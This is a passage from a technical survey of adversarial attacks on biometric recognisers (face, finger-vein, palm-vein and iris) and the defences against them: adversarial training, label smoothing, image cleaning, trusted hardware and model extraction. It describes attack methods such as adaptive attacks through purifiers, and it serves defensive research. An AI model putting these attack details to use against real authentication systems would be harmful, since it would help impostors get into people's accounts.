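2. It holds the weights fixed and alters the images in nine PGD steps to raise the loss, calculating a new gradient for each step.
3. It holds the altered images fixed, computes how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

This procedure needs ten gradient calculations per batch, compared with one in ordinary training, so a training run of one day would take about ten days. Preparing the altered images in advance wouldn't work, because the weights change after every batch and alterations computed for earlier weights soon stop being the most damaging ones.

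Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. Suppose a certain pixel is usually 100 in images of one finger and 110 in images of another. An ordinary network can use this difference, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels can raise the first finger's pixel to 108, which is closer to the second finger's value. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to ignore differences of less than about 16 grey levels at a single pixel, even though many of them help to tell honest users apart. This could be a particular problem for vein images, which have low contrast.

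### From labels to embeddings

During training, Yang and colleagues computed the attacks on the classification loss, because the labels are still available then. To test the trained recognisers, they attacked the distance between embeddings instead.

The next table compares ordinary and adversarially trained recognisers that use four losses, all of which separate people by angle. ArcFace is the additive angular margin loss described earlier. Accuracy is the share of pairs of photographs that the recogniser correctly judged to show the same person or different people, so guessing would give about 50%. The last two columns give the median change, in grey levels, that an iterated version of FGSM needed to impersonate someone.

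| Loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial training | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 88.9% | 1.25 | 12.69 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 85.0% | 0.92 | 10.64 |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 86.2% | 1.09 | 10.02 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 87.7% | 1.25 | 11.42 |

After adversarial training, the attacker had to change the image 9 to 12 times as much. For evasion, the median change rose from between 1.4 and 1.8 grey levels to just under 10. But the ArcFace recogniser's error rate on clean images rose from 0.3% to 12.3%, which few banks could accept. Part of that increase may come from other differences in how the networks were trained. The team that trained on adversarial examples in the 2025 face recognition challenge also did badly on clean images.

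The margin losses alone gave no such protection. Impersonation attacks on an ordinary recogniser trained with a plain classification loss needed a median change of 1.41 grey levels, slightly more than for any of the four recognisers in the table.

Adversarial training also gave weaker protection against a kind of change it had not used. When Yang and colleagues limited the root-mean-square change across the image instead of the largest change to any pixel, the training raised the median change needed to impersonate someone under ArcFace from 0.64 to 2.61. This was about a fourfold increase, compared with ninefold under the per-pixel limit. Kilany and Mahfouz say more generally that networks trained against one attack remain vulnerable to others.

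Developers can also train on the embeddings. *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) combines adversarial examples with a penalty based on the triplet loss. With this method, attempts to impersonate other people, including people outside the training set, succeeded less often, but accuracy fell slightly on two face datasets.

Comparable results for finger-vein and iris recognisers are hard to find. VeinGuard, which Hemis and colleagues describe, cleans the image before recognition instead.

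### What AGVBench found for veins

Developers of vein recognisers have too few training images, so they already use data augmentation, which makes extra examples by altering existing images or their labels. The 2026 benchmark *AGVBench* compares 30 augmentation methods on five palm- and finger-vein collections and seven networks. None of the methods is adversarial training, but the benchmark measures how well the resulting networks withstand FGSM and PGD attacks.

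Methods that mix images generally gave the best accuracy on clean images. The simplest, MixUp, averages two images and their labels:

new image = λ · first image + (1 − λ) · second image

new label = λ · first label + (1 − λ) · second label

MixUp blends two training images and their labels, with λ as the weight of the first image. With λ = 0.7, pixels of 200 and 100 become 170, and the label becomes 70% the first hand and 30% the second. On VERA220, a palm-vein collection from 110 people, MixUp raised the accuracy of the ResNet18 network from 71.45% to 95.27%.

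The advantage was less consistent for finger veins. On SDUMLA-HMT, MixUp lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 84.51% to 79.87%, while RICAP, which pastes together parts of four images, raised it to 98.66%. On FV-USM, RandAugment, which applies random alterations to single images, worked best for ResNet18, raising its accuracy from 38.52% to 93.90%.

Label smoothing leaves the images alone and softens the labels. If yₖ is 1 for the correct person and 0 for everyone else, the softened label is

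yₖ′ = (1 − α) · yₖ + α / K

where K is the number of people and α sets the amount of smoothing. With 500 fingers and α = 0.1, the value used in AGVBench, the correct finger gets 0.9002 and each other finger gets 0.0002. The network then has less reason to become extremely confident.

The benchmark's attack results cover only two palm-vein collections, TJU600 and SCUT1100, and the table gives ResNet18's accuracy on both. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and PuzzleMix also aligns the important parts before mixing.

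| Training method | TJU600, clean | TJU600, FGSM | TJU600, PGD | SCUT1100, clean | SCUT1100, FGSM | SCUT1100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 85.55% | 40.93% | 30.45% | 96.05% | 90.38% | 89.86% |
| MixUp | 93.90% | 18.80% | 4.87% | 99.09% | 91.73% | 85.58% |
| PuzzleMix | 95.25% | 30.75% | 6.70% | 99.13% | 93.49% | 89.55% |
| CutMix | 92.97% | 51.53% | 28.13% | 98.76% | 95.53% | 94.55% |
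| Random noise | 85.17% | 53.98% | 49.55% | 88.65% | 77.89% | 77.40% |
| Label smoothing | 94.88% | 75.18% | 70.37% | 98.35% | 96.34% | 96.18% |

Label smoothing's best-known results, 75.18% under FGSM and 70.37% under PGD, are only for this network on TJU600. The smoothed network's higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gain, because it also kept about 74% of that accuracy under PGD, compared with about 36% for the network without augmentation.

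The mixing methods' poor resistance on TJU600 did not fully carry over to SCUT1100, where CutMix did better than no augmentation under both attacks and MixUp did slightly better under FGSM. AGVBench attributes MixUp's weakness to soft labels that blur the boundaries between people. Soft labels can't be the whole explanation, because label smoothing also uses them and increased resistance.

The choice of network mattered at least as much. This table gives accuracy under PGD without augmentation and with label smoothing. The last two networks are transformers.

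| Network | TJU600, none | TJU600, smoothed | SCUT1100, none | SCUT1100, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.45% | 70.37% | 89.86% | 96.18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.68% | 69.43% | 83.75% | 92.51% |
| FVRASNet | 0% | 0.30% | 0.14% | 11.73% |
| AMPVNet | 15.93% | 45.73% | 85.27% | 95.49% |
| StarLKNet-S | 6.73% | 58.73% | 85.76% | 92.27% |
| ViT-small | 0.48% | 6.67% | 46.40% | 61.16% |
| Swin-T | 0% | 0.73% | 30.36% | 73.18% |

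Label smoothing hardly helped FVRASNet, even though the network was designed for finger veins. Adding random noise to its training images worked much better on SCUT1100, raising its accuracy under PGD attacks to 57.20%.

#### How small the attacks were

AGVBench's budget of 0.2 grey levels is one-fortieth of the 8 levels common in research on adversarial training. In the earlier linear example, where one grey level shifted the score by 0.20, a change of 0.2 levels would raise the stranger's score by 0.04, from 0.44 to 0.48, which is still below the threshold of 0.50.

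The face results are similar. Under the iterated attack, the median change needed for impersonation ranged from 0.77 to 1.41 grey levels across the 15 ordinary face recognisers in RobFR. A recogniser with no defence could therefore withstand most attacks at AGVBench's budget. AGVBench is better for identifying fragile networks, such as those that fell to zero, than for showing that a network is safe.

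The attacks also targeted the labels of people in the training set rather than a verification threshold, so an attack aimed directly at a template could have a higher or lower success rate than these figures.

### When the gradient points the wrong way

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the images that fool the network. Rounding an iris code is a simple example, and an attacker can get around it with a surrogate.

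A network's gradient can also be usable but lead an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose an evader wants to push a score of 0.70 below a threshold of 0.50 and can move the image up to 8 units left or right along some line. Moving left lowers the score slowly, to 0.62 at the limit. Moving right first raises it to 0.71, then lowers it to 0.30. An attack that starts in the middle follows the slope to the left and fails, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the recogniser is safe. The same attack would reach 0.30 if it started 4 units to the right, beyond the small rise.

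#### Does label smoothing survive stronger attacks?

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing generally improves resistance to several attacks, including FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested this more severely on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using α = 0.9 and allowing changes of up to 8 grey levels. The table compares its smoothed network with a standard adversarially trained one.

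| Attack | Accuracy, label smoothing | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD aimed at different wrong classes in turn | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

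Label smoothing seems to protect the recogniser better than adversarial training does under ordinary PGD, and it lowers accuracy on clean images far less. But label smoothing fails almost completely under the stronger attacks, while the adversarially trained network loses only about two more percentage points of accuracy.

The last row is a particularly clear sign of gradient masking. An attacker who computed the changes on a different network did much more damage than one who ran ordinary PGD with full access to the target. Full access should not make an attack weaker, so the target's gradient must have been a poor guide to which changes would work.

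Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, measured accuracy can depend heavily on which starting image the tester chooses. The smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the attack started from the original image, but only 8.49% when it started from a black one. The adversarially trained network kept 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively.

Fu and colleagues explain part of this with the margin M, the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its output for a wrong one. In ordinary training the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Label smoothing adds a term that penalises large margins:

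loss = (α / K) · ΣMᵢ + log( 1 + Σe^(−Mᵢ) )

where both sums run over the wrong classes. If all the margins are equal, the loss is lowest when

M = log( (K − (K − 1)α) / α )

With ten classes, this gives a margin of about 4.5 for α = 0.1 and 0.75 for α = 0.9. Smaller outputs do not by themselves make a network more robust, because dividing every output by ten does not change which class scores highest. Fu and colleagues conclude that the training also changes the direction of the gradient, but did not establish why.

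AGVBench's networks show the same loss of confidence. On TJU600, the smoothed ResNet18 was right 94.88% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 47.88 percentage points on average. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, the network must have been underconfident, with an average confidence of about 47%.

Some of the resistance behind AGVBench's 70.37% may still be real. Fu and colleagues found a strong effect on PGD only when α was above 0.3, whereas AGVBench used 0.1 and a much smaller budget. PGD was also stronger than FGSM in AGVBench, as it should be, but weaker in Fu and colleagues' test. However, AGVBench used only FGSM and PGD, and label smoothing is known to mislead both attacks.

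#### Adaptive attacks

How well a defence has been tested depends on the strongest attack tried against it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Against label smoothing, it could start from many points, vary the step size, and try changes computed on an ordinary network. For a vein recogniser, it should also replace the label with a real template and measure how often the cosine similarity crosses the operating threshold.

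Gradient masking can also make adversarial training look more effective than it is. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) demonstrates this with an adversarial training procedure that deliberately includes label smoothing. The network stayed accurate on clean images and seemed more robust under PGD, but masking had inflated the robustness result. Many of the best adversarial training methods of the time also used label smoothing, so the use of adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a model is as robust as it seems.

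Yang and colleagues' face recognisers showed less sign of the problem. For the adversarially trained ArcFace network under the root-mean-square limit, the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the median change needed to impersonate someone only from 2.61 to 2.35. This was only one additional attack, however, so a better one could still exist.

### Guarantees instead of tests

Certified robustness means proving mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the decision for a given image, whatever method the attacker uses. Gradient masking cannot inflate the result, because the proof does not depend on an attack failing.

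One way to get a guarantee for embeddings is to limit how fast the network's output can change. Suppose that changing the image by a distance r never moves the embedding by more than Lr. Then a stranger cannot be accepted if the change to the image is smaller than

safe distance = ( distance to template − largest accepted distance ) / L

The distance between two embeddings of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos). A threshold of 0.50 therefore corresponds to a distance of 1, and a stranger with a cosine of 0.20 is at a distance of about 1.26. If the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the safe distance is about 0.26. In a 224 × 224 image, this covers a change of about 0.3 grey levels in every pixel, or about 67 levels in a single pixel.

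A smaller L would extend the guarantee, but it would also limit how far apart the network can place images of different fingers. The guarantee covers only small changes to the stranger's image. It does not cover an attacker who injects a copy of the victim's own image or presents a good physical fake.

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that researchers have proposed a certifiably robust face recogniser. The paper's own attack generates a whole face instead of slightly changing an existing one, so a certificate for small changes does not cover it.

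## Cleaning or rejecting perturbed images before recognition

Adversarial training changes the recogniser, but a developer can instead leave it unchanged and put a second program in front of it. This program either cleans the image, so that the recogniser identifies the right person, or detects that someone has altered the image and rejects it.

Cleaning and detection give the same result against an impostor, but different results against someone evading identification. If an impostor injects an image of their own finger, altered to match a customer, perfect cleaning would restore the impostor's vein pattern, which the recogniser would reject, and a detector would reject the image outright. If a wanted traveller alters an iris image, successful cleaning reveals who they are, while a detector only alerts the border guard to a problem with the scan.

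Cleaning can also remove or invent details that distinguish one person from another, and a detector sometimes turns away honest users.

### Removing frequency bands from iris images

A wavelet transform separates the coarse content of an image from its fine content. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference. For example, pixels with values of 100 and 106 have an average of 103 and a half-difference of 3. If an attacker raises the first by 4 and lowers the second by 4, they become 104 and 102. The average is still 103, but the half-difference is now −1. Setting the half-difference to zero makes both pixels 103, with or without the attack. This removes the attack, but also the real contrast between the two pixels.

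The method works only if the attack is in the fine detail. If the attacker raises both pixels by 4, the average rises to 107 and the whole change survives.

Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Iris Examples Using Wavelet Decomposition*, applied this idea to the unwrapped iris. Splitting the image twice in both directions gives 16 frequency bands of 16 × 128 pixels each. They then trained a small auto-encoder for each band on genuine irises. To find the bands that an attack has disturbed, the software compares each auto-encoder's error with its usual error:

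αᵢ = error on band i of this image / average error on band i of genuine images

A band whose error rises from its usual 2 to 3 has a ratio of 1.5, so it is more suspicious than one whose error rises from 10 to 11, a ratio of 1.1. The software sets the bands with the highest ratios to zero and rebuilds the image. It uses this cleaned image only to detect attacks, and reports one if the cleaned image matches a different person from the original.

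Soleymani and colleagues tested it on 231 people, using FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Each attack stopped when more than 32% of the iris code's bits had changed. The table gives the share of images that the method classified correctly.

| Bands removed | Genuine images | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
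| 1 | 99.10% | 12.57% | 8.31% | 18.35% |
| 3 | 98.86% | 27.38% | 20.72% | 37.53% |
| 5 | 98.21% | 61.74% | 55.43% | 84.36% |
| 6 | 98.07% | 81.23% | 75.59% | 78.21% |
| 7 | 97.87% | 78.18% | 71.81% | 70.42% |

The low figures in the first row probably cover attacked images only. Soleymani and colleagues describe a test set that is half genuine and half attacked, and a method that classifies 99% of genuine images correctly would score at least 49% on such a set. If the figures do cover only attacked images, the best setting for FGSM misses about one attacked image in five and raises a false alarm for about 2% of honest users. The best setting also depends on the attack, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

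A second version also replaces the remaining bands with the auto-encoders' output, which raised the FGSM figure slightly, to 81.65%. A third removes bands at random, rebuilds the image up to 30 times and takes a majority vote. It detected 76.08% of the FGSM images. The alternatives did worse. MagNet, which uses a single auto-encoder for the whole image, reached 57.08%, and JPEG compression reached 45.15%.

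These figures do not measure how well the recogniser identifies people from cleaned images. Meenakshi and Maragatham (2021) measured this in *A Self Supervised Defending Mechanism Against Adversarial Iris Attacks* for a network that combines wavelets with a U-Net, a denoising design that passes fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones.

| Attack | Accuracy before attack | Under attack | After cleaning |
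|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.01% | 90.24% | 92.24% |
| Repeated FGSM | 98.01% | 86.70% | 86% |
| DeepFool | 98.01% | 93.83% | 94.8% |

Cleaning recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to FGSM and none of the accuracy lost to repeated FGSM. Meenakshi and Maragatham nevertheless present the method as a large improvement, because they compare its score of 92.24% with Soleymani and colleagues' 81.65%, which is a detection rate on different images. Meenakshi and Maragatham's own network scored 90.24% without cleaning.

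*An Optimised Defensive Technique to Recognize Adversarial Iris Images Using Curvelet Transform* (Meenakshi, 2023) replaces wavelets with curvelets, which represent curved edges more efficiently. It reports an average accuracy of 95.8%, but its accuracies before and after FGSM are identical to those reported in 2021, even though the image collection is different.

### Rebuilding the image with a generator

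Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, replaces the whole image. The developer first trains a generator on genuine images, so that it turns any latent vector z into a realistic one. For each new image x, the software then searches for the vector whose image comes closest:

z* = the z that minimises ‖ G(z) − x ‖²

The recogniser receives the generator's output G(z*) instead of the input image x. If the generator can produce only clean vein images, it cannot reproduce the attacker's pattern of tiny changes.

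The generator may also be unable to reproduce an unusual branch in a customer's veins, so the cleaned image would show a more typical finger. This is a serious risk with small collections like the one on which a generator failed in the master-vein experiments. The search is also slow because it needs many gradient steps for every scan.

VeinGuard adapts the idea to palm veins. According to *Transformer Based Defense GAN Against Palm-Vein Adversarial Attacks* (2023), its generator uses a transformer that works on local areas of the image. A second network, the encoder, learns to turn an incoming image directly into an input for the generator, which avoids having to search for one. The two networks in effect form an auto-encoder, and the attack may get through if the encoder learns to pass on too much detail.

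### Rebuilding veins from stored patterns

*MsMemoryGAN* tries to prevent this by restricting what the decoder receives. Two encoders summarise the palm image at different scales. The software compares each summary with a memory of 1,000 patterns learned from genuine images, and replaces the summary with a weighted mixture of the most similar ones:

ẑ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

Here the m's are the stored patterns and the w's are weights that add up to 1. The software sets very small weights to zero and rescales the rest. For example, with weights of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 and a cut-off of 0.05, the third pattern drops out and the other two weights become about 0.61 and 0.39. Without this step, a mixture of many patterns could reproduce the attack.

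During training, the system learns to reproduce genuine images pixel by pixel and to match the features another network extracts from them. A further network classifies patches as rebuilt or real, which discourages blurring. Qin, Fu and Zhang (2026) describe the same basic design in the journal version.

The 2024 experiments used near-infrared palm images of 600 hands from Tongji University (TJU) and 500 hands from Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). The table gives the average accuracy of eight recognition networks. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries.

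| Image given to the recogniser | TJU, FGSM and PGD | PolyU, FGSM and PGD | TJU, SPSA | PolyU, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.9% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 95.6% |
| Attacked, not cleaned | 60.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% | 38.0% |
| Cleaned by Defense-GAN | 66.1% | 57.5% | 61.3% | 53.0% |
| Cleaned by MagNet | 78.9% | 66.1% | 78.1% | 51.8% |
| Cleaned by VeinGuard | 76.9% | 73.8% | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| Cleaned by DiffPure | 66.7% | 87.8% | 65.9% | 87.2% |
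| Cleaned by MsMemoryGAN | 92.7% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

MsMemoryGAN did best on average in all four tests. Other methods sometimes reduced accuracy more than the attack did. The FV_CNN network recognised 78.6% of the TJU images under a PGD attack, but only 49.8% after DiffPure had cleaned them and 35.7% after Defense-GAN had. The experiment did not test cleaned genuine images, so it does not show how many honest users the recogniser would reject because of MsMemoryGAN.

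The attacks also seem weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the white-box attacks could change each pixel by about 3 to 13 grey levels on TJU and 51 to 77 on PolyU. Without any cleaning, FVRASNet kept 78.9% accuracy on TJU under PGD with a limit of 8 grey levels per pixel. In AGVBench, PGD with a limit of 0.2 levels cut the same design's accuracy on a Tongji palm collection to zero. Differences in training might explain part of this gap, but PGD also did less damage than the single-step FGSM to five of the eight networks on TJU, which suggests that PGD was poorly tuned.

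The training and test images came from the same hands, with 15 training images and 5 test images per hand on TJU. A bank's future customers won't be in the training set, so a memory of other people's patterns may represent their veins less accurately.

### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, uses one for cleaning. It first adds noise deliberately:

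noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. The model then removes the noise and fills in the fine detail from what it has learned about natural images.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of attacked and natural images steadily more similar, and *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) attributes DiffPure's success to this result. But noise also makes different people's images more similar, so enough noise to mask a strong attack can also mask the person's identity.

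Adding random noise is not enough to remove an attack, because the attacker's computed changes remain in the image and affect recognition more than much larger random changes do. The cleaning model has to replace the fine detail that contains those changes, but in an iris that detail also contains much of the information that identifies the person.

The right amount of noise is hard to choose, and *MsMemoryGAN* attributes DiffPure's blurred palm images to this difficulty. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a method that chooses a separate noise level for each sample. Pei (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, preserves coarse content by copying it from the incoming image at each denoising step. If an attacker changes that coarse content, Pei's method may copy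 the changes too.

#### What cleaning costs honest users

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, tested their IWMF-Diff system on face images, measuring both its security and its drawbacks for honest users. The system blurs the image before adding noise. It picks 3 × 3 windows at random and replaces all nine pixels in each with their average. For a 100 × 100 pixel image, it does this 2,500 times. A diffusion model trained on celebrity faces then restores the image.

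The table shows the results for the InsightFace recogniser. All rows except the first give the share of impersonation attempts that succeeded.

| Test | No cleaning | DiffPure | IWMF-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users rejected | 0.28% | 5.00% | 3.22% |
| PGD, white-box, 8 grey levels | 100% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| FGSM, white-box, 8 grey levels | 100% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| DI²-FGSM, black-box, 4 grey levels | 95.00% | 41.67% | 28.53% |
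| Square, black-box queries, 8 grey levels | 100% | 20.4% | 19.8% |

DiffPure stopped nearly all PGD attacks, but the system using it rejected one genuine user in twenty, compared with about one in 360 without it. Part of this increase comes from the different thresholds chosen for the two systems.

DI²-FGSM succeeded far more often than PGD, even though it could change each pixel only half as much and didn't use the target's weights. Its changes have to work on resized and padded copies of the image, and they apparently survive cleaning better too. A test that uses only ordinary PGD can therefore make a cleaning method seem much safer than it is.

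There are few published tests of diffusion cleaning on finger veins or irises, so the palm-vein results are the closest evidence. *IVORY* cleans face images that people have altered for privacy, but it evaluates gender, ethnicity and age group, which a cleaned image can preserve without preserving the person's identity.

### Measuring the gap between the original and the cleaned image

Cleaning also provides a way to detect an attack. If C is the cleaning program and f the recogniser, the system can measure

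gap = 1 − cos( f(x), f(C(x)) )

and reject the image if the gap is too large. In an invented example, cleaning a genuine image might shift the embedding slightly and give a gap of 0.05, while removing an attack might give 0.40. A threshold of 0.15 would separate them. The software can also compare the pixels instead of the embeddings. *MsMemoryGAN* notes that altered images should have larger reconstruction errors than normal ones, but does not report how well these errors work as a detector.

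*MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one diffusion model both to detect altered voice recordings and to clean them. A vein or iris system could similarly clean an image if the gap is moderate and ask the user to try again if it is very large.

A large gap can also occur without an attack. The cleaner may change a diseased iris or a rare vein pattern more than a typical one, so the system could reject the same people at every visit.

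A gap detector makes the attacker's task harder, but an attack that survives cleaning can still pass it. If the original and cleaned images both give embeddings within 15° of the victim's template, the two embeddings are at most 30° apart, so the gap is at most 0.13, below the example's threshold. The attacker has to get much closer to the template than they would to fool the recogniser alone, which accepts anything within 60° at a threshold of 0.50.

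### Attacks computed through the cleaning step

In most of these experiments, the attacker computed the changes against the recogniser alone and did not design the images to survive cleaning. The next table compares the defences and shows which ones faced an adaptive attack.

| Defence | Images | Attack and budget in grey levels | Without defence | With defence | Effect on genuine images | Adaptive test |
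|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets, six bands removed | BIOMDATA irises | FGSM, budget not given | – | 81.23% of attacks detected | About 2% flagged | No |
| Wavelets and U-Net | CASIA irises | FGSM, budget not given | 90.24% accuracy | 92.24% accuracy | Not reported | No |
| Defense-GAN | TJU palm veins | FGSM and PGD, 3 to 13 | 60.5% accuracy | 66.1% accuracy | Not reported | No |
| VeinGuard | TJU palm veins | FGSM and PGD, 3 to 13 | 60.5% accuracy | 76.9% accuracy | Not reported | No |
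| MsMemoryGAN | TJU palm veins | FGSM and PGD, 3 to 13 | 60.5% accuracy | 92.7% accuracy | Not reported | No |
| DiffPure | LFW faces | PGD, 8 | 100% of attacks succeed | 0.4% succeed | False rejections rise from 0.28% to 5.00% | Yes, 99.4% succeed |
| IWMF-Diff | LFW faces | PGD, 8 | 100% of attacks succeed | 0.8% succeed | False rejections rise from 0.28% to 3.22% | Yes, 77.4% succeed |

In their adaptive attack, Wang and colleagues clean the current image at every step, calculate how the cleaned image should change to match the victim, and apply that change to the uncleaned image:

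z = xₜ + α · sign( gradient of cos( f(c), t ) with respect to c ), where c = C(xₜ)

This shortcut treats the cleaning program as if it left the image unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need the program's gradient. The approximation is reasonable because a good cleaning program changes most images only slightly. It raised the success rate against DiffPure to 99.4%. The random windows in IWMF-Diff reduced the rate, but more than three quarters of attempts still succeeded.

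The same shortcut should work on MsMemoryGAN, VeinGuard and the wavelet methods, but how well is unknown. With the auto-encoder methods, an attacker could also calculate the exact gradient, because the cleaner and the recogniser together form one larger network. Wang and colleagues describe auto-encoder defences as ineffective against adaptive attacks and say that defences using generative adversarial networks can be vulnerable too. A generator restricted to realistic veins can still produce many different people's veins, so the attacker can look for a change that makes it produce the wrong person's.

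#### Why diffusion models are hard to test

A full attack on a diffusion cleaner must calculate gradients through every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps with a 2-gigabyte model take up to 25 gigabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore used approximations, the most precise of which, according to *NADD* (2026), is to run the denoising in fewer, longer steps.

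A poor approximation of the gradient makes the defence look stronger than it is. DiffPure's reported accuracy under attack was 70.64% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a later evaluation found such gains had been overestimated. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a simpler cleaner, with only nine steps, using the gradient through the whole defence. After 100 rounds with a budget of 8 grey levels, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or 9 of the 64 images. The attack took two days on two data-centre graphics processors, which is feasible for a criminal targeting a valuable account.

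Stopping an attack too early also makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested diffusion cleaners on images of web pages. Running the attack for longer lowered accuracy by another 15 points with one cleaner and 2.5 points with a second.

Randomness also makes testing harder. The cleaner adds different noise each time, so an altered image may work once and fail the next time. An attacker can prepare for this by averaging the gradient over many runs (*NADD*'s tests use 20). The attacker can also submit the same image again, as with the fingerprint fakes, so a test that allows only one attempt per image understates the risk.

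## Running the model in protected hardware or under encryption

An attacker usually needs the recogniser's weights to compute image changes that survive a cleaning program, and a stolen template gives them an exact target. Developers can try to secure both the weights and the templates by running the recogniser in protected hardware, computing on encrypted data, or storing templates in a form that they can cancel and replace.

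### What there is to protect

*eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) gives the example of a company that installs face login on all its laptops. Each laptop holds a copy of the network, which the company has retrained on its employees' faces. Someone who steals a laptop and reads the weights can compute images that defeat the login, reconstruct noisy but recognisable training images, and test whether a particular person works for the company.

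Hiding the weights turns this white-box attack into a black-box one, which makes all three harder. In one earlier experiment that Schlögl and Böhme cite, attackers could tell with 92% accuracy whether a person's data was in the training set. Their accuracy fell to 66% when the system returned only a label, compared with 50% for guessing.

The weights also have to stay unaltered, because someone who can change them can plant a backdoor. Images and templates need protection because a customer whose finger-vein data is stolen can't replace the finger as they would a bank card.

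As the transfer attacks on face recognisers showed, secret weights do not stop attacks computed on a surrogate model.

### Copying a model through queries

An attacker can also build a surrogate from the target's own answers, which is called model extraction. They submit many images, record each output, and train a network s to reproduce the outputs of the target f:

loss = ‖ s(x) − f(x) ‖²

How fast this works depends on what the system returns. An embedding of 512 32-bit numbers gives 16,384 bits per query. A similarity score gives a single number, and an accept-or-refuse decision gives one bit.

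The earlier linear recogniser multiplies each of 50,176 pixels by a weight. If it returned exact scores, an attacker could find every weight by changing one pixel at a time. At one query every five seconds, this would take about three days. A real network is harder to copy exactly, but even a rough copy can serve as a surrogate.

Protected hardware doesn't prevent extraction, because the attacker uses only the outputs that the system gives to everyone. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) conclude in *SOTER* that the only general defences are to authenticate whoever sends queries and to limit how many they can send. More specific defences include PRADA, which looks for unusual distances between successive queries. A vein or iris system can also return only its decision, without the embedding or score.

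### Recognition inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor area that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel's version for individual programs is called SGX, and its protected memory regions are called enclaves. Phones and small devices often use ARM's TrustZone, which divides the whole device into a "secure world" and a "normal world".

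A finger-vein recogniser could run in an enclave as follows:

1. The machine loads the recognition program into the enclave, without its secret weights. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the program, a short value that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. The processor signs the hash and the enclave's public key with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
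3. The model's supplier checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. This check is called remote attestation.
4. The supplier encrypts the weights with the enclave's public key and sends them. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The sensor sends an encrypted vein image to the enclave, which decrypts it, computes the embedding and compares it with the template.
6. The enclave signs its decision together with a fresh random number from the cash machine, so that nobody can replay an old acceptance.

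The enclave can "seal" weights or templates, encrypting them with a key derived from the hardware so they can be stored while the power is off.

Each part of this procedure leaves a gap that the designer has to close separately. Attestation checks the program when it loads, so it does not detect a weight that changes in memory later. The sensor also has to authenticate itself to the enclave, or an attacker can inject an image on the cable and the enclave will process it normally. TrustZone helps because it can restrict access to peripherals such as cameras.

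Sealed data is also vulnerable because it sits on an ordinary disk. Schlögl and Böhme warn of rollback attacks, in which an attacker who can't read an encrypted file replaces it with an older copy. If the file stores the number of failed attempts, restoring an earlier copy gives the attacker more tries. A hardware counter that can only go up prevents this.

Steiakakis and Vasiliadis (2026), in *Trusted Yet Flexible*, point out that files in pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can run hidden code when opened. Their system accepts only ONNX files, which describe a network as data, and compares each file with a stored checksum before running it.

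### Memory and speed

In the first version of SGX, all enclaves on a machine share 128 MB of protected memory, of which programs can use about 100 MB. When an enclave needs more, SGX encrypts some of its memory, moves it to ordinary memory and fetches it back later, which takes time. TrustZone devices typically reserve only tens of megabytes per application.

*InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis) measured this slowdown for eight networks on such a machine. The supporting software used 59 MB, which left about 41 MB for the network. Moving data in and out had only a small effect on networks that needed little more than the available memory. EfficientNet V2, which takes up 451 MB on disk, ran 3.65 times slower inside the enclave, so a customer would wait almost five seconds instead of about 1.3. The other large networks ran 2.15 to 2.38 times slower.

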